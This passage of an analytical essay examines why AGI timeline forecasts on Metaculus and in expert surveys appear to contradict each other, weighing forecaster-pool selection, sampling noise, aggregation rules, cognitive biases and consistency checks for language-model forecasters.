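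It doesn't take much selection to do this. Let *s* be the share of people with short timelines in the whole crowd, and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the fractions of the short-timeline and long-timeline groups who answer a question. The long-timeline group is the majority of those who answer if

*r*₂/*r*₁ > *s*/(1 − *s*)

Here *s* is 0.6, so people with long timelines only need to be more than 1.5 times as likely to answer.

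Means are less fragile in this example. The mean dates are about 2032.6 for weak AGI and 2035.8 for general AI, which is the right order. But if only the 40 answered the weak AGI question and only the 60 answered the general AI question, the means would be 2036 and 2031. In general, if *r* is a person's chance of answering and *x* is their date, selection shifts the expected mean by approximately

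covariance of *r* and *x* / average of *r*

For the weak AGI question, this is 0.96/0.7, or about 1.4 years. The formula does not include the number of forecasters, so a larger group with the same habits has the same bias.

### Who answers which AGI question

Forecaster pools on AGI questions vary enormously in size. These are the numbers of forecasters that Metaculus listed in 2026:

| Question | Forecasters |
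|---|---|
| General AI question | about 1,900 |
| Weak AGI question | about 1,800 |
| Gap question | 357 |
| Will humans be extinct five years after AGI? | 168 |
| Will a for-profit corporation's research group build the first AGI? | 129 |
| Will a government project's research group build it? | 97 |
| How many biological humans will there be five years after AGI? | 41 |
| What will world GDP growth be five years after AGI? | 35 |
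| How many people will die of infectious diseases five years after AGI? | 14 |

A copy of the question list that Longterm Wiki saved on 20 March 2026 similarly shows that about 1,700 people had forecast the weak AGI date, but only 94 had forecast whether there would be a universal basic income five years after AGI.

The corporation question had 129 forecasters and the government question had 97, so at least 32 people, about a quarter of the larger group, answered the first but not the second. A reader who adds the two forecasts of 87% and 11% is therefore combining forecasts from different groups of people.

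Two questions with similar numbers of forecasters can also have different forecasters. The 1,800 people on the weak AGI question and the 1,900 on the general AI question could be almost the same people or, in principle, have nobody in common.

Publicity probably explains much of the difference in size. News stories and blog posts cite the two main date questions, which each have more than 650 comments, while the gap question has 51. Effort may also matter, because someone with a rough idea of when AGI will arrive can answer a date question in a minute, but forecasting disease deaths in a world with AGI takes much more thought.

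People who doubt that AGI will come this century have little reason to forecast what will happen five years after it arrives. If they also tend to think AI is not very dangerous, their absence pushes the forecast probability of extinction above what the whole crowd believes. But people who expect extinction also have little to gain by answering, since nobody would be around to collect points for a correct prediction, and their absence could push the forecast down. It's hard to tell from first principles which effect is larger.

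### How a pool changes as a question ages

The weak and general AI questions opened in 2020, so their pools include people who joined when AGI was a niche interest and others who joined after ChatGPT. Metaculus' question about who will develop the first AGI opened in August 2025, so its pool includes only people who have been active since then.

A commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* suggested that the average quality of forecasters falls as a pool grows, which is plausible if the keenest people arrive first. The aggregate doesn't necessarily get worse, because individual errors cancel out better in a larger group. But the change could mean that a large, famous question and a small, obscure one reflect the views of different sorts of people.

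Newcomers can have a large effect on the Community Prediction because it gives recent forecasts more weight. The casens gap question had a median of 42.2 months when 283 people had answered it. The table below gives its later figures, and the last column shows the share of the weight that newcomers would have held if no earlier forecaster had updated or dropped out.

| Forecasters | Median gap | Newcomers since the previous figure | Newcomers' share of the weight |
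|---|---|---|---|
| 283 | 42.2 months | – | – |
| 320 | 29.9 months | 37 | 68% |
| 332 | 32.8 months | 12 | 30% |
| 357 | 28.1 months | 25 | 51% |

The 37 new people could have lowered the forecast by a year while the other 283 kept their original views. Alternatively, the 283 could have changed their minds and the newcomers could have agreed with them.

The forecasters in a pool can change even when their number stays about the same. Anthony's weak AGI question had 1,674 forecasters in summer 2025, when its median was 19 April 2027. By March 2026 it still had about 1,700, but the median had moved almost a year later, to 11 April 2028. The median then moved back to September 2027 as the count reached about 1,800. The newest 56 of 1,700 forecasters hold half the weight, so a small group of new forecasters could have caused either move.

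Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by surveying the same people each time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both the first and eighth rounds of a survey. Respondents rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. New members can't explain either rise.

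### Sampling noise is a different problem

The median of a small pool is unreliable even when people join at random, because the pool may happen to contain a larger share of optimists than the wider population.

If a random pool has an odd number of people, *n*, its median's position in the wider population has a standard deviation of 50/√(*n* + 2) percentile points. The median therefore falls within about 98/√(*n* + 2) points of the 50th percentile 95% of the time.

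To see what this means in months, imagine a large population in which the median person expects a gap of 30 months between weak AGI and general AI. A quarter expect less than 15 months and a quarter expect more than 60, with the logarithms of the gaps following a bell curve. Random pools of various sizes would show these medians 95% of the time:

| Forecasters in the pool | Percentiles of the population | Median gap shown |
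|---|---|---|
| 17 | 28th to 72nd | 16 to 55 months |
| 94 | 40th to 60th | 23 to 39 months |
| 357 | 45th to 55th | 26 to 34 months |
| 1,800 | 48th to 52nd | 28 to 32 months |

With 17 people, chance alone could nearly halve or nearly double the answer. With 357, it would rarely move the answer by more than four months. However, recency weights reduce those 357 people to an effective number of about 70, which gives a range of about 22 to 41 months. If real disagreement about the gap is similar to this, sampling noise would be unlikely to turn 57 months into 26.

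Two Metaculus questions have pools about as small as the one in the first row of the table. Both ask about world GDP per person five years after AGI, but one counts only biological humans and the other also counts digital humans. The median is $25,700 for the first, from 18 forecasters, and $23,800 for the second, from 17. If both questions use the same total GDP, counting more people must lower the average, so the medians are in the right order. But with so few forecasters, the order could easily have been reversed.

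A larger pool reduces sampling noise but not selection bias. If 17 people were drawn at random from a huge crowd with the same 60–40 split as in the first example, they would have a long-timeline majority, and so report 2036 for weak AGI, about 20% of the time. The chance falls to about 4% for a random pool of 71 and to practically zero for one of 1,701. But if every group in the original example were 100 times larger, the weak AGI question would have 7,000 forecasters and the general AI question 8,000, and the medians would still be 2036 and 2031.

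### The same question put to different groups

Asking two groups of forecasters the same question at the same time is the clearest way to find out how much they differ.

In August 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed its own staff and the American public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

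*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (9bow, 2026), a Korean summary of the report, describes how the surveys worked. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to resemble the US population. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all departments and did not weight their answers. Half of the adults answered about 2027 instead of 2030, so the 39% comes from the other half, which is still large enough that sampling noise should be only a couple of percentage points.

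The two surveys offered slightly different answer options. Adults could answer "don't know", which 12% to 21% did, depending on the question, and the analysis left those answers out. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. This difference can't account for the gap. Even if 21% of adults had answered "don't know" to the Nobel question, and all of them expected such a discovery to be possible by 2030, including them would raise the figure for adults from 39% to 52%, still 39 percentage points below the staff.

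When Morning Consult asked another 7,613 adults in September, the figure was 44%. Sampling noise doesn't easily explain a change this large, so opinion may have shifted or the second panel may have contained somewhat different people. The change is still small compared with the 52-point difference between adults and staff.

With a difference this large, a minority of enthusiasts can change an aggregate. If just over 21% of a crowd answered like Anthropic's staff and the rest answered like US adults, most of the crowd would expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

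Sacher and colleagues found that, in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each. The groups seem to reason about jobs in much the same way but start from very different expectations of AI, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole difference to ignorance on one side or wishful thinking on the other.

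### Superforecasters and Metaculus in 2022

Different pools also gave very different AGI dates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts over four months in 2022. They worked in teams and tried to persuade each other. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports these median dates for "advanced AI":

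| Group | Forecasters | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2060 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2046 |
| Experts on AI | 9 | 2046 |

On 31 October 2022, when the tournament's forecasts closed, Metaculus had 2028 for the weak AGI question and 2040 for the general AI question.

The tournament's definition combined parts of both Metaculus questions. The two-hour adversarial Turing test, the academic questions and the programming problems came from the general AI question, and Montezuma's Revenge came from the weak AGI question. The definition omitted the general AI question's requirement to assemble a model Ferrari.

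Removing the Ferrari requirement can only make AGI easier to reach, and few people would expect an Atari game to delay a system that could pass all the other tests. The tournament's date should therefore have been at most slightly later than the one on Metaculus' general AI question, but the superforecasters' date was 20 years later. The different aggregation rules could account for some of this gap, since the tournament used plain medians. But the superforecasters' date was also 14 years later than that of the tournament's experts, whose answers to the same question were aggregated by the same rule.

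The pools were small, and only about two in five of the tournament's superforecasters and a quarter of its experts gave a date for advanced AI. The median of 33 people's forecasts typically falls between the 33rd and 67th percentiles of forecasts in the population they came from. The 14-year difference is therefore a rough estimate of how much superforecasters and experts disagreed, and the nine AI experts add little precision.

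The tournament and a survey after it also produced an apparent contradiction, with both superforecasters and experts giving a lower probability for a later deadline. In the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In the survey, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. For experts, the medians were 45.5% by 2050 and 25% by 2070.

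At most 31 superforecasters had answered the Bostrom question, while 78 answered the later survey. This difference in pools could produce the reversal on its own. If 16 of the 31 gave at least 21% and the other 47 people in the survey all gave 13% or less, the median of the 78 could still be 13%. But the definitions also differed. The survey required AI that could fully replace human labour, or that transformed the world as much as such AI would, and Bostrom might accept less. The survey also offered no reward for accuracy. Any of these differences could explain the figures, and so could forecasters contradicting themselves.

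### A tenfold disagreement that may not be about people

A well-known disagreement about AI risk is much harder to interpret. Samotsvety (2022), the small group of forecasters with strong records, estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers did not intend, would take over by 2100. At the time, people compared this with a Metaculus estimate of 2% to 2.5% for an AI catastrophe.

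The pools differed, but so did the questions. Samotsvety picks its members, while anyone can open a Metaculus account, and many Metaculus forecasters spread their effort thinly over hundreds of questions. Samotsvety forecast whether AI would take control, assuming that no other catastrophe came before sufficiently advanced AI. The Metaculus estimate came from its Ragnarök series, which is about disasters that kill a large part of the world's population, and an AI could take control without killing that many people.

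The wording of a question can greatly affect the forecast. On Metaculus alone, the forecast is 1% for extinction after AGI and 40% for existential risk from AGI. Some of this 40-fold difference may also come from different pools of forecasters, but the effect of wording may be large enough that the tenfold gap between Samotsvety and Metaculus can't safely be attributed to who made the forecasts.

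The same caution applies to another pair of figures in Hadshar's comparison. Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, while the tournament's superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists. Both groups had been chosen for forecasting skill. But Samotsvety's figure dates from January 2023, after ChatGPT came out, and the group defined AGI as an AI that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human. Samotsvety's members had also taken a particular interest in AI, which probably matters at least as much as skill in explaining the gap.

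### Different pools can agree

The 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute found much less disagreement between experts and superforecasters. Respondents forecast the year in which most members of the survey's panel would agree that AGI exists. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert forecast was 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast was 2047.

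The three-year difference is small compared with the experts' uncertainty, since their median forecasts gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' date was later than the experts' in 2022 but slightly earlier in 2026, so a question with more superforecasters in its pool does not necessarily have a later date.

How much groups differ also depends on what they are forecasting. The institute asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take human experts eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2037. But when the institute asked how long the tasks AI could do at that success rate would be by the end of 2026, their answers were 3.5, 3.4 and 3 hours. The short-term forecasts were probably closer because recent results left less room for disagreement.

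### When different pools are the real cause

When 1,800 forecasters answer one question and 357 answer another, differences between the two groups could explain the contradiction, but the counts alone don't show that they do. If a fraction *f* of a large pool also answers a second question, the median forecast of that subgroup on the first question can be anywhere from the 50*f*th percentile of the full pool to the (100 − 50*f*)th. That range is from about the 10th to the 90th percentile for 357 people out of 1,800, and from about the 3rd to the 97th for 94 out of 1,700.

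Fairly modest selection could explain why the median dates on Metaculus are 57 months apart while the median answer to the gap question is 26 months. Suppose 1,800 people answer both date questions and all expect weak AGI in the same month. Of these, 1,260 expect general AI 57 months later and 540 expect it 26 months later, so the median dates are 57 months apart. Now suppose 179 people from the smaller group (about a third) and 178 from the larger one (about 14%) answer the gap question. The median of their answers is 26 months.

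But the same counts are equally consistent with the 357 being a fair sample of the 1,800. The mismatch would then have to come from something else, such as the difference between two medians not equalling the median difference, forecasts that people forgot to update, or forecasters who contradict themselves. Selection can explain the mismatch only if people who answered the gap question hold different views from those who skipped it, and the difference is large enough and in the right direction. The 2022 tournament and Anthropic's surveys show that groups can differ that much, but not that these two Metaculus groups do. Finding out would require the individual forecasts, including the dates given by people who also answered the gap question.

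## Evidence that individual forecasters are inconsistent

If a survey assigns questions to respondents at random, the groups answering different questions should hold nearly the same views. AI Impacts, a research group, does this in its surveys of AI researchers, and the answers still conflict by decades.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. It asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asks others the same question about every *occupation*. It tells both groups to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, explains in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology* (2025) that each person is randomly assigned one version of a question. In the 2023 survey, 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about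 occupations.

These are the years by which the aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Different pools can't explain a gap this large. If the two groups in 2023 had answered the same question, their medians would rarely have differed by more than about four percentile points by chance. Skipped questions could also make the pools differ, but on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and the lowest response rate for any question was 90%. Even if the 10% who skipped that question were all the people with the latest dates, the median of the rest would be the 45th percentile of the full group.

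The actual difference is far bigger. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined the raw answers. Among people who gave the number of years until a 50% chance, the median was 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations. The 85th percentile for tasks was 50 years, so the median answer for occupations was later than at least 85% of the answers for tasks.

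The gap is already in the raw answers, so AI Impacts did not create it by fitting and averaging gamma curves, but the averaging does affect its size. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed horizons. For occupations, the longest horizon was 50 years, and the median answer there was only 10%, so these respondents' curves reach 50% beyond the longest horizon they were asked about. Adamczewski also found that the probabilities for occupations in 2080 and 2100 form one large cluster near zero and another near 100%. The year in which the average crosses 50% therefore depends heavily on how many people are in each cluster, which makes 2116 a poor guide to what a typical researcher expects.

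### Does doing every task include doing every job?

If an occupation is a complicated task, or a bundle of tasks, then machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Full automation of occupations would then have to come no later than full automation of tasks. Averaging preserves this order when every respondent is coherent, so coherent respondents who read the questions this way could not have produced the published dates.

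Grace originally meant "task" to be this broad, according to the LessWrong post *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, whose author worked at AI Impacts during the later two surveys. The post describes several ways the respondents might be consistent after all.

One possible explanation is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". This would explain the answers only if respondents thought such a disruption was more likely than not. On average, they gave a 55% chance of machines doing every task within 40 years, assuming no disruption, and a 25% chance of machines doing every occupation within 50 years, without that assumption. If doing every task includes doing every occupation, 25% must be at least 55% times the chance of avoiding a disruption for 40 years, so that chance can be no higher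 than about 45%. (This treats opinions about disruption and about AI as uncorrelated.) It's hard to believe that most of the field expects a major disruption to science, and the post's author doubts that many respondents read the wording so closely.

Respondents may also have thought about adoption when they read "full automation of labor", despite being told not to. If so, they forecast that employers would keep hiring people for more than 50 years after machines could do the same work better and more cheaply.

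The post's preferred explanation is that people imagine a "task" as something narrow and well specified, which the examples could encourage. Before the main question, one group forecast four tasks from a list of 39, such as folding laundry. The other group forecast four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Respondents expected the jobs of surgeon and AI researcher to be automated later than any of the 39 tasks. If the examples shaped how people understood "every task" and "every occupation", the two groups were forecasting different events.

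The survey is strong evidence that differing forecaster pools and averaging did not cause the contradiction, but weaker evidence that individual researchers contradict themselves, because nobody had to answer both questions. A respondent who saw the questions side by side might explain the difference or notice a mistake.

Another pair of dates in the survey is in the wrong order. In the 2023 aggregate forecast, machines had a 50% chance of doing every task within 24 years, but a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, only within 27 years. Here too, most people who answered one question did not answer the other. A respondent could also argue that human workers can't solve such problems, so they aren't among the tasks in question.

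### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

A cleaner comparison within the same survey keeps the event, the definition and the instructions fixed. AI Impacts again asked for either years or probabilities, and assigned the format at random. The forecast for machines doing every task reached 50% after 17 years among people who gave years and after 34 years among those who gave probabilities.

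Aggregation can't explain this difference, because the median date and median probability must match if every forecaster is consistent. Respondents who gave years had a median date 20 years away, so the median probability at 20 years should have been at least 50%, apart from sampling noise. In Adamczewski's table, it is 30%. A sizeable number of respondents would therefore have given a different forecast if they had been asked in the other format.

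The same thing happened with single occupations. Among people who gave probabilities, the median answer was a 50% chance that retail sales would be automated by 2043, whereas 85% of people who gave years expected the chance to reach 50% by then.

Some respondents contradicted themselves on a single question. In 2023, 196 people, or 7% of the sample, gave lower probabilities for longer time horizons. Seven of them also gave answers that added up to 100%, as if AI Impacts had asked them to divide the probability between periods. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the team treated falling probabilities as errors and deleted the answers. That is sensible for estimating a date, but it makes respondents look more consistent in the published curves than they were.

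### When the same person answers both questions

Psychologists have studied this kind of inconsistency for decades. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments on what they called the conjunction fallacy, which is judging "A and B" to be more likely than A alone.

In the best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. The students chose whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

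In another experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 93 people in 1980 to forecast how the tennis champion Björn Borg would do if he reached the next Wimbledon final. The participants ranked possible results by probability, and 72% ranked "Borg will lose the first set but win the match" above "Borg will lose the first set". The first result sounds more like Borg, who usually won, but it can't be more likely than the second.

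Professional forecasters made the same error at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the combined scenario more believable even though it was less probable.

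AI Impacts' 2023 survey has a similar result. One of its three randomly assigned questions about extinction asked for the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another asked for the chance that this will happen because humans are unable to control advanced AI. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. But the median was 5% for the first and 10% for the second, and the means were 16.2% and 19.4%. The difference between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, and the medians were also 5% and 10% in the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* calls the answers mostly consistent. That is fair if the question is whether researchers think the risk is negligible, but the narrower outcome got the higher estimates, which is a problem for anyone who wants to combine the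 numbers.

People's estimates can also change when an event is unpacked, or divided into its parts. Tversky and Derek Koehler reported in 1994 that students estimated, on average, that 58% of deaths were from natural causes. When students judged the parts separately, they gave 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, for a total of 73%. Naming heart disease and cancer reminds people of causes they might not think of when asked only about "natural causes".

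Craig Fox and Tversky found the same effect when each person judged both the whole and the parts. They asked 50 basketball fans for the chance that each remaining team would win the 1995 NBA championship, and then for the chance that the winner would come from each division and each conference. The probabilities totalled about 100% for the two conferences, 144% for the four divisions and 240% for the eight teams. A forecasting site that asked separately whether each of eight companies would build the first AGI might get a total well over 100% even if the same people answered all eight questions.

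These experiments don't measure how often people on Metaculus make such mistakes, and small changes in format can greatly change the error rate. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many out of 100 men instead, only 25% did. Metaculus forecasters also have weeks to think, are scored on accuracy, and have other people to point out their errors.

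### How much of this is noise?

A forecaster with coherent beliefs can still give incoherent answers, because people don't report the same probability every time. Suppose someone's considered view is 30% for A and 25% for "A and B", but each reported answer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The difference between the two answers is then 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 7.1. About 24% of the time, the person would rate "A and B" as more likely than A.

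Errors of this kind are as likely to widen the difference as to narrow it, so they can't push the rate above 50%. Something else must explain the 72% for Borg and the 85% for Linda.

Fintan Costello and Paul Watts proposed in 2014 that noise might still be enough, if it enters at an earlier stage. In their model, people judge the probability of an event by recalling cases and counting how many fit. They misread each case with probability *d*. An event with true frequency *p* then gets counted when a case fits and the person reads it correctly, or when it doesn't fit and they misread it, so the average judgement is

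*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*d* = (1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*

The mistakes are random, but they pull judgements towards 50%. For *n* exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen, the average total is

(1 − 2*d*) + *nd* = 1 + (*n* − 2)*d*

A person's probabilities for two outcomes add up to 100% however noisy their judgments are, but with more outcomes the noise pushes the total above 100%. An error rate of 0.23 gives totals of 100% for two conferences, 146% for four divisions and 238% for eight teams, very close to the basketball fans' totals. To explain high rates of the conjunction fallacy, Costello and Watts also assume that people misread combined events more often than single ones, which further raises estimates for unlikely combinations.

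Their model also predicts that some contradictions should cancel out. For any two events,

P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B)

and the noise adds 2*d* to each side, so people should satisfy this equation on average even while breaking other rules. In Costello and Watts's experiments, they did.

For an AGI forecast, this means that averaging over a large crowd doesn't necessarily remove the effects of random error. But this kind of noise can't explain why, in the AI Impacts data, the median probability of machines doing every task was 30% at the horizon where answers in the other format implied at least 50%, because in the model someone whose true probability is 50% still says 50% on average.

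### Answering the label instead of the criteria

A forecaster may have coherent beliefs and report them without error, but forecast a different event from the one the question describes. The weak and general AI questions have long resolution criteria (the written conditions that decide the answer), and people can easily respond to the word "AGI" rather than to those conditions.

In an online forum discussion about Metaculus' AGI dates, one participant called both questions bad because it was unclear which one people were forecasting. The tests are all short, so a system might pass them and still be unable to replace office workers, who have to manage long projects. A system that could replace them might also fail to qualify. At the time, a judge in a Turing test could identify any mainstream chatbot by asking how to make chemical weapons, because it would refuse to answer. The limit of ten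 SAT exams in the training data is also hard to verify, because AI companies rarely reveal what they train on.

Another participant thought this made the short timelines unreasonable, and that forecasters on a site like Metaculus have no excuse for ignoring the criteria. In a separate exchange, someone summarised the general AI question as a forecast of AI "better than humans at all relevant tasks". A reader objected that the criteria require much less, and expected Metaculus forecasters to put quite a bit of weight on the exact wording. Neither discussion produced data on how people actually answer.

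This kind of misreading could produce the original mismatch in one person's forecasts. For example, someone might expect weak AGI in April 2026 and what they would call real AGI in June 2028, but think nobody will bother to have a robot build the model Ferrari until January 2031. If they follow the criteria for the general AI question but rely on the label when they answer the gap question, they will enter dates 57 months apart and a gap of 26 months. These answers contradict each other under the questions as written, even though they accurately describe what the person expects.

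It is also a plausible reading of the gap between tasks and occupations, and it makes contradictions harder to count. A test based only on the numbers will flag both this person and someone whose views really do conflict.

### AI forecasters that contradict themselves

AI systems provide a useful comparison because one model can answer every linked question. Researchers can then examine its forecasts directly, without aggregation or differences between forecaster pools. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard forecasting questions.

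The main set of tests comes from Daniel Paleka and colleagues, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). They generate groups of questions with known logical links, ask a model for its probability F on each, and check the answers against rules such as these:

| Check | Rule | An AGI example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | AGI arrives before 2035; AGI does not arrive before 2035 |
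| Paraphrase | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same | The same question in different words |
| Consequence | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | AGI before 2030; AGI before 2035 |
| And/or | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | AGI before 2035; a company builds the first AGI; either; both |

Paleka and colleagues measure a model's inconsistency by how much someone could improve its score, whatever happens, just by removing the contradiction. Counting broken rules would treat a slip of one percentage point like one of fifty. Suppose a model gives 60% to AGI before 2035 and 60% to no AGI before 2035. One of the two must happen, so the squared errors will be 0.16 and 0.36, a total of 0.52. Changing both forecasts to 50% would make the total 0.50 in either case, a guaranteed improvement of 0.02. For coherent forecasts, the guaranteed improvement is zero. This example uses the Brier score, but the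 idea works with other scoring rules.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that Paleka and colleagues found substantial violations of consistency even in models that reason at length before answering. They also found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. In later work the paper describes, training a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions made it more consistent, even though it wasn't trained for consistency. Part of a model's inconsistency therefore seems to be ordinary forecasting error that shows up as a contradiction.

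However, coherence and accuracy are only loosely related. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures the coherence of stock market forecasts by calculating the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. The models differed more in coherence than in accuracy, so one model could contradict itself much more than another with a similar accuracy score. Forecasts with many logical connections were less coherent, even from models that did well on simpler ones. This is worrying for AGI questions, which combine orderings, deadlines, gaps and conditions.

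Contradictions also appear in forecasting systems that look up information before they answer. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) gives the example of a system asked separately whether a candidate will win by at least 1% of the vote and by at least 5%. If the system researches each question afresh, it may weigh the evidence differently the second time and give the larger margin the higher probability. Comparing the reasoning behind the two answers improved consistency and accuracy, which suggests that the system had not used all the information it had on each question.

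A person who forecasts one AGI question in 2022 and another in 2025 similarly has only a vague memory of the earlier reasoning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses a design that can distinguish this problem from a poor grasp of probability. It checks whether a model's answers to linked questions would allow a set of bets that guarantees a loss, then collects the same probabilities together in a single chat. A model that is coherent only in the single chat can follow the rules of probability but doesn't apply them unless the questions are presented together.

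Conditional questions, such as how likely a catastrophe is if AGI arrives in the 2030s, may cause a different kind of inconsistency. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a condition was. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the models were still behind the best human forecasters on such questions. For now, a model's forecast of what follows AGI may conflict with its forecast of AGI itself.

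## Tests that separate artifacts from real inconsistency

Someone with access to every individual forecast could find out why two aggregates contradict each other by removing the possible causes one at a time.

On an invented site, a date question with 500 forecasters gives a 52% chance of general AI before 2035. A by-date question with 200 forecasters gives a 38% chance that some AI will be able to assemble the model Ferrari before 2035. General AI requires that ability, so it can't be more likely than the ability itself, but the site's forecast for it is 14 percentage points higher. One hundred people, the overlap group, have a standing forecast on both questions.

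### Six checks, in order

1. Check that the resolution criteria really imply the relation. If they don't, there is no contradiction to explain. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* defines each check in two parts for this reason: a relation between the questions (for example, one is the negation of the other) and a condition on the forecasts (they add up to about 1). Small differences in wording matter. On Metaculus, "before 2035" ends as 1 January 2035 begins, but some readers would take "by 2035" to include the whole year, and Metaculus now recommends "before" as much clearer. Its staff can also clarify the criteria of an open question, so early forecasters may have answered a slightly different one.

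2. Take both aggregates at the same moment. In late October 2025, the page for Anthony's weak AGI question gave a date of 17 October 2027, while a copy of the page for casens's gap question, saved at about the same time, gave 27 September 2027 for the same question. Twenty days is trivial beside a mismatch of several years, but it could put two milestones in the wrong order if people expect them close together.

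3. Recompute both aggregates with equal weights. If the contradiction disappears, recency weighting caused it. On the invented site, the forecasts become 48% for general AI and 37% for the robot, so 3 of the 14 points came from the weights. MetaculR (2022), a package for the programming language R, did this recalculation for Metaculus questions. In one example from MetaculR's documentation, the median was 72% with recency weights and 78% without them, while the mean stayed within a point of the median both times. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* also concludes that weights seem to matter much more than the aggregation rule, which is a good reason to test them first.

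4. Use one aggregation rule for both questions. The invented site uses a mixture for the date question and a median for the by-date question. Taking the mean for both raises the robot forecast from 37% to 40%, which leaves a contradiction of 8 points. If it had disappeared, the difference in rules would have been the cause.

5. Restrict both questions to the overlap group. Here the 100 people who answered both give the robot 46% and general AI 41%, which is the right order. The remaining contradiction therefore came from the people who answered only one question.

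6. Count the people in the overlap group whose own forecasts break the relation. This is worth doing even if the fifth check removed the contradiction, because an average can hide people who contradict themselves.

| | General AI before 2035 | Robot before 2035 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As displayed | 52% | 38% | +14 |
| Equal weights | 48% | 37% | +11 |
| Equal weights, mean for both | 48% | 40% | +8 |
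| Overlap group only | 41% | 46% | −5 |

The number of points attributed to each cause depends partly on the order of the checks. If the site's analyst restricted the pools first and then removed the recency weights, the weights might account for 1 point or 5 instead of 3, because they would apply to different people. The final row would be the same.

### Splitting the difference into three parts

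Once both questions use the same weights and the same rule, the difference between them splits exactly into three parts. Let *a* be the aggregate for the first question (the robot) and *b* the aggregate for the second (general AI), with "all" meaning everyone who answered that question and "both" meaning the overlap group:

*b*(all) − *a*(all) = [*a*(both) − *a*(all)] + [*b*(both) − *a*(both)] + [*b*(all) − *b*(both)]

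The first bracket is the selection effect on the robot question, the middle one is the difference within the overlap group, and the last is the selection effect on the general AI question. For the invented site:

48 − 40 = (46 − 40) + (41 − 46) + (48 − 41) = 6 − 5 + 7 = 8

The formula works for any aggregation rule because the two figures for the overlap group each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. With the mean, each selection effect is the share of the pool outside the overlap group multiplied by the difference between the two groups' averages. The 100 people who forecast only the robot gave it an average of 34%, so the selection effect on that question is 0.5 × (46 − 34) = 6 points. If nearly everyone who answered a question is in the overlap group, the selection effect can only be small, however unusual the other forecasts are.

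A mismatch within the overlap group means different things for different relations. For an ordering, a difference with the wrong sign proves that at least one member contradicted themselves, since coherent forecasters with equal weights can't produce it. For three exclusive outcomes under the median, or for gaps between dates, a mismatch can appear even when every member is coherent.

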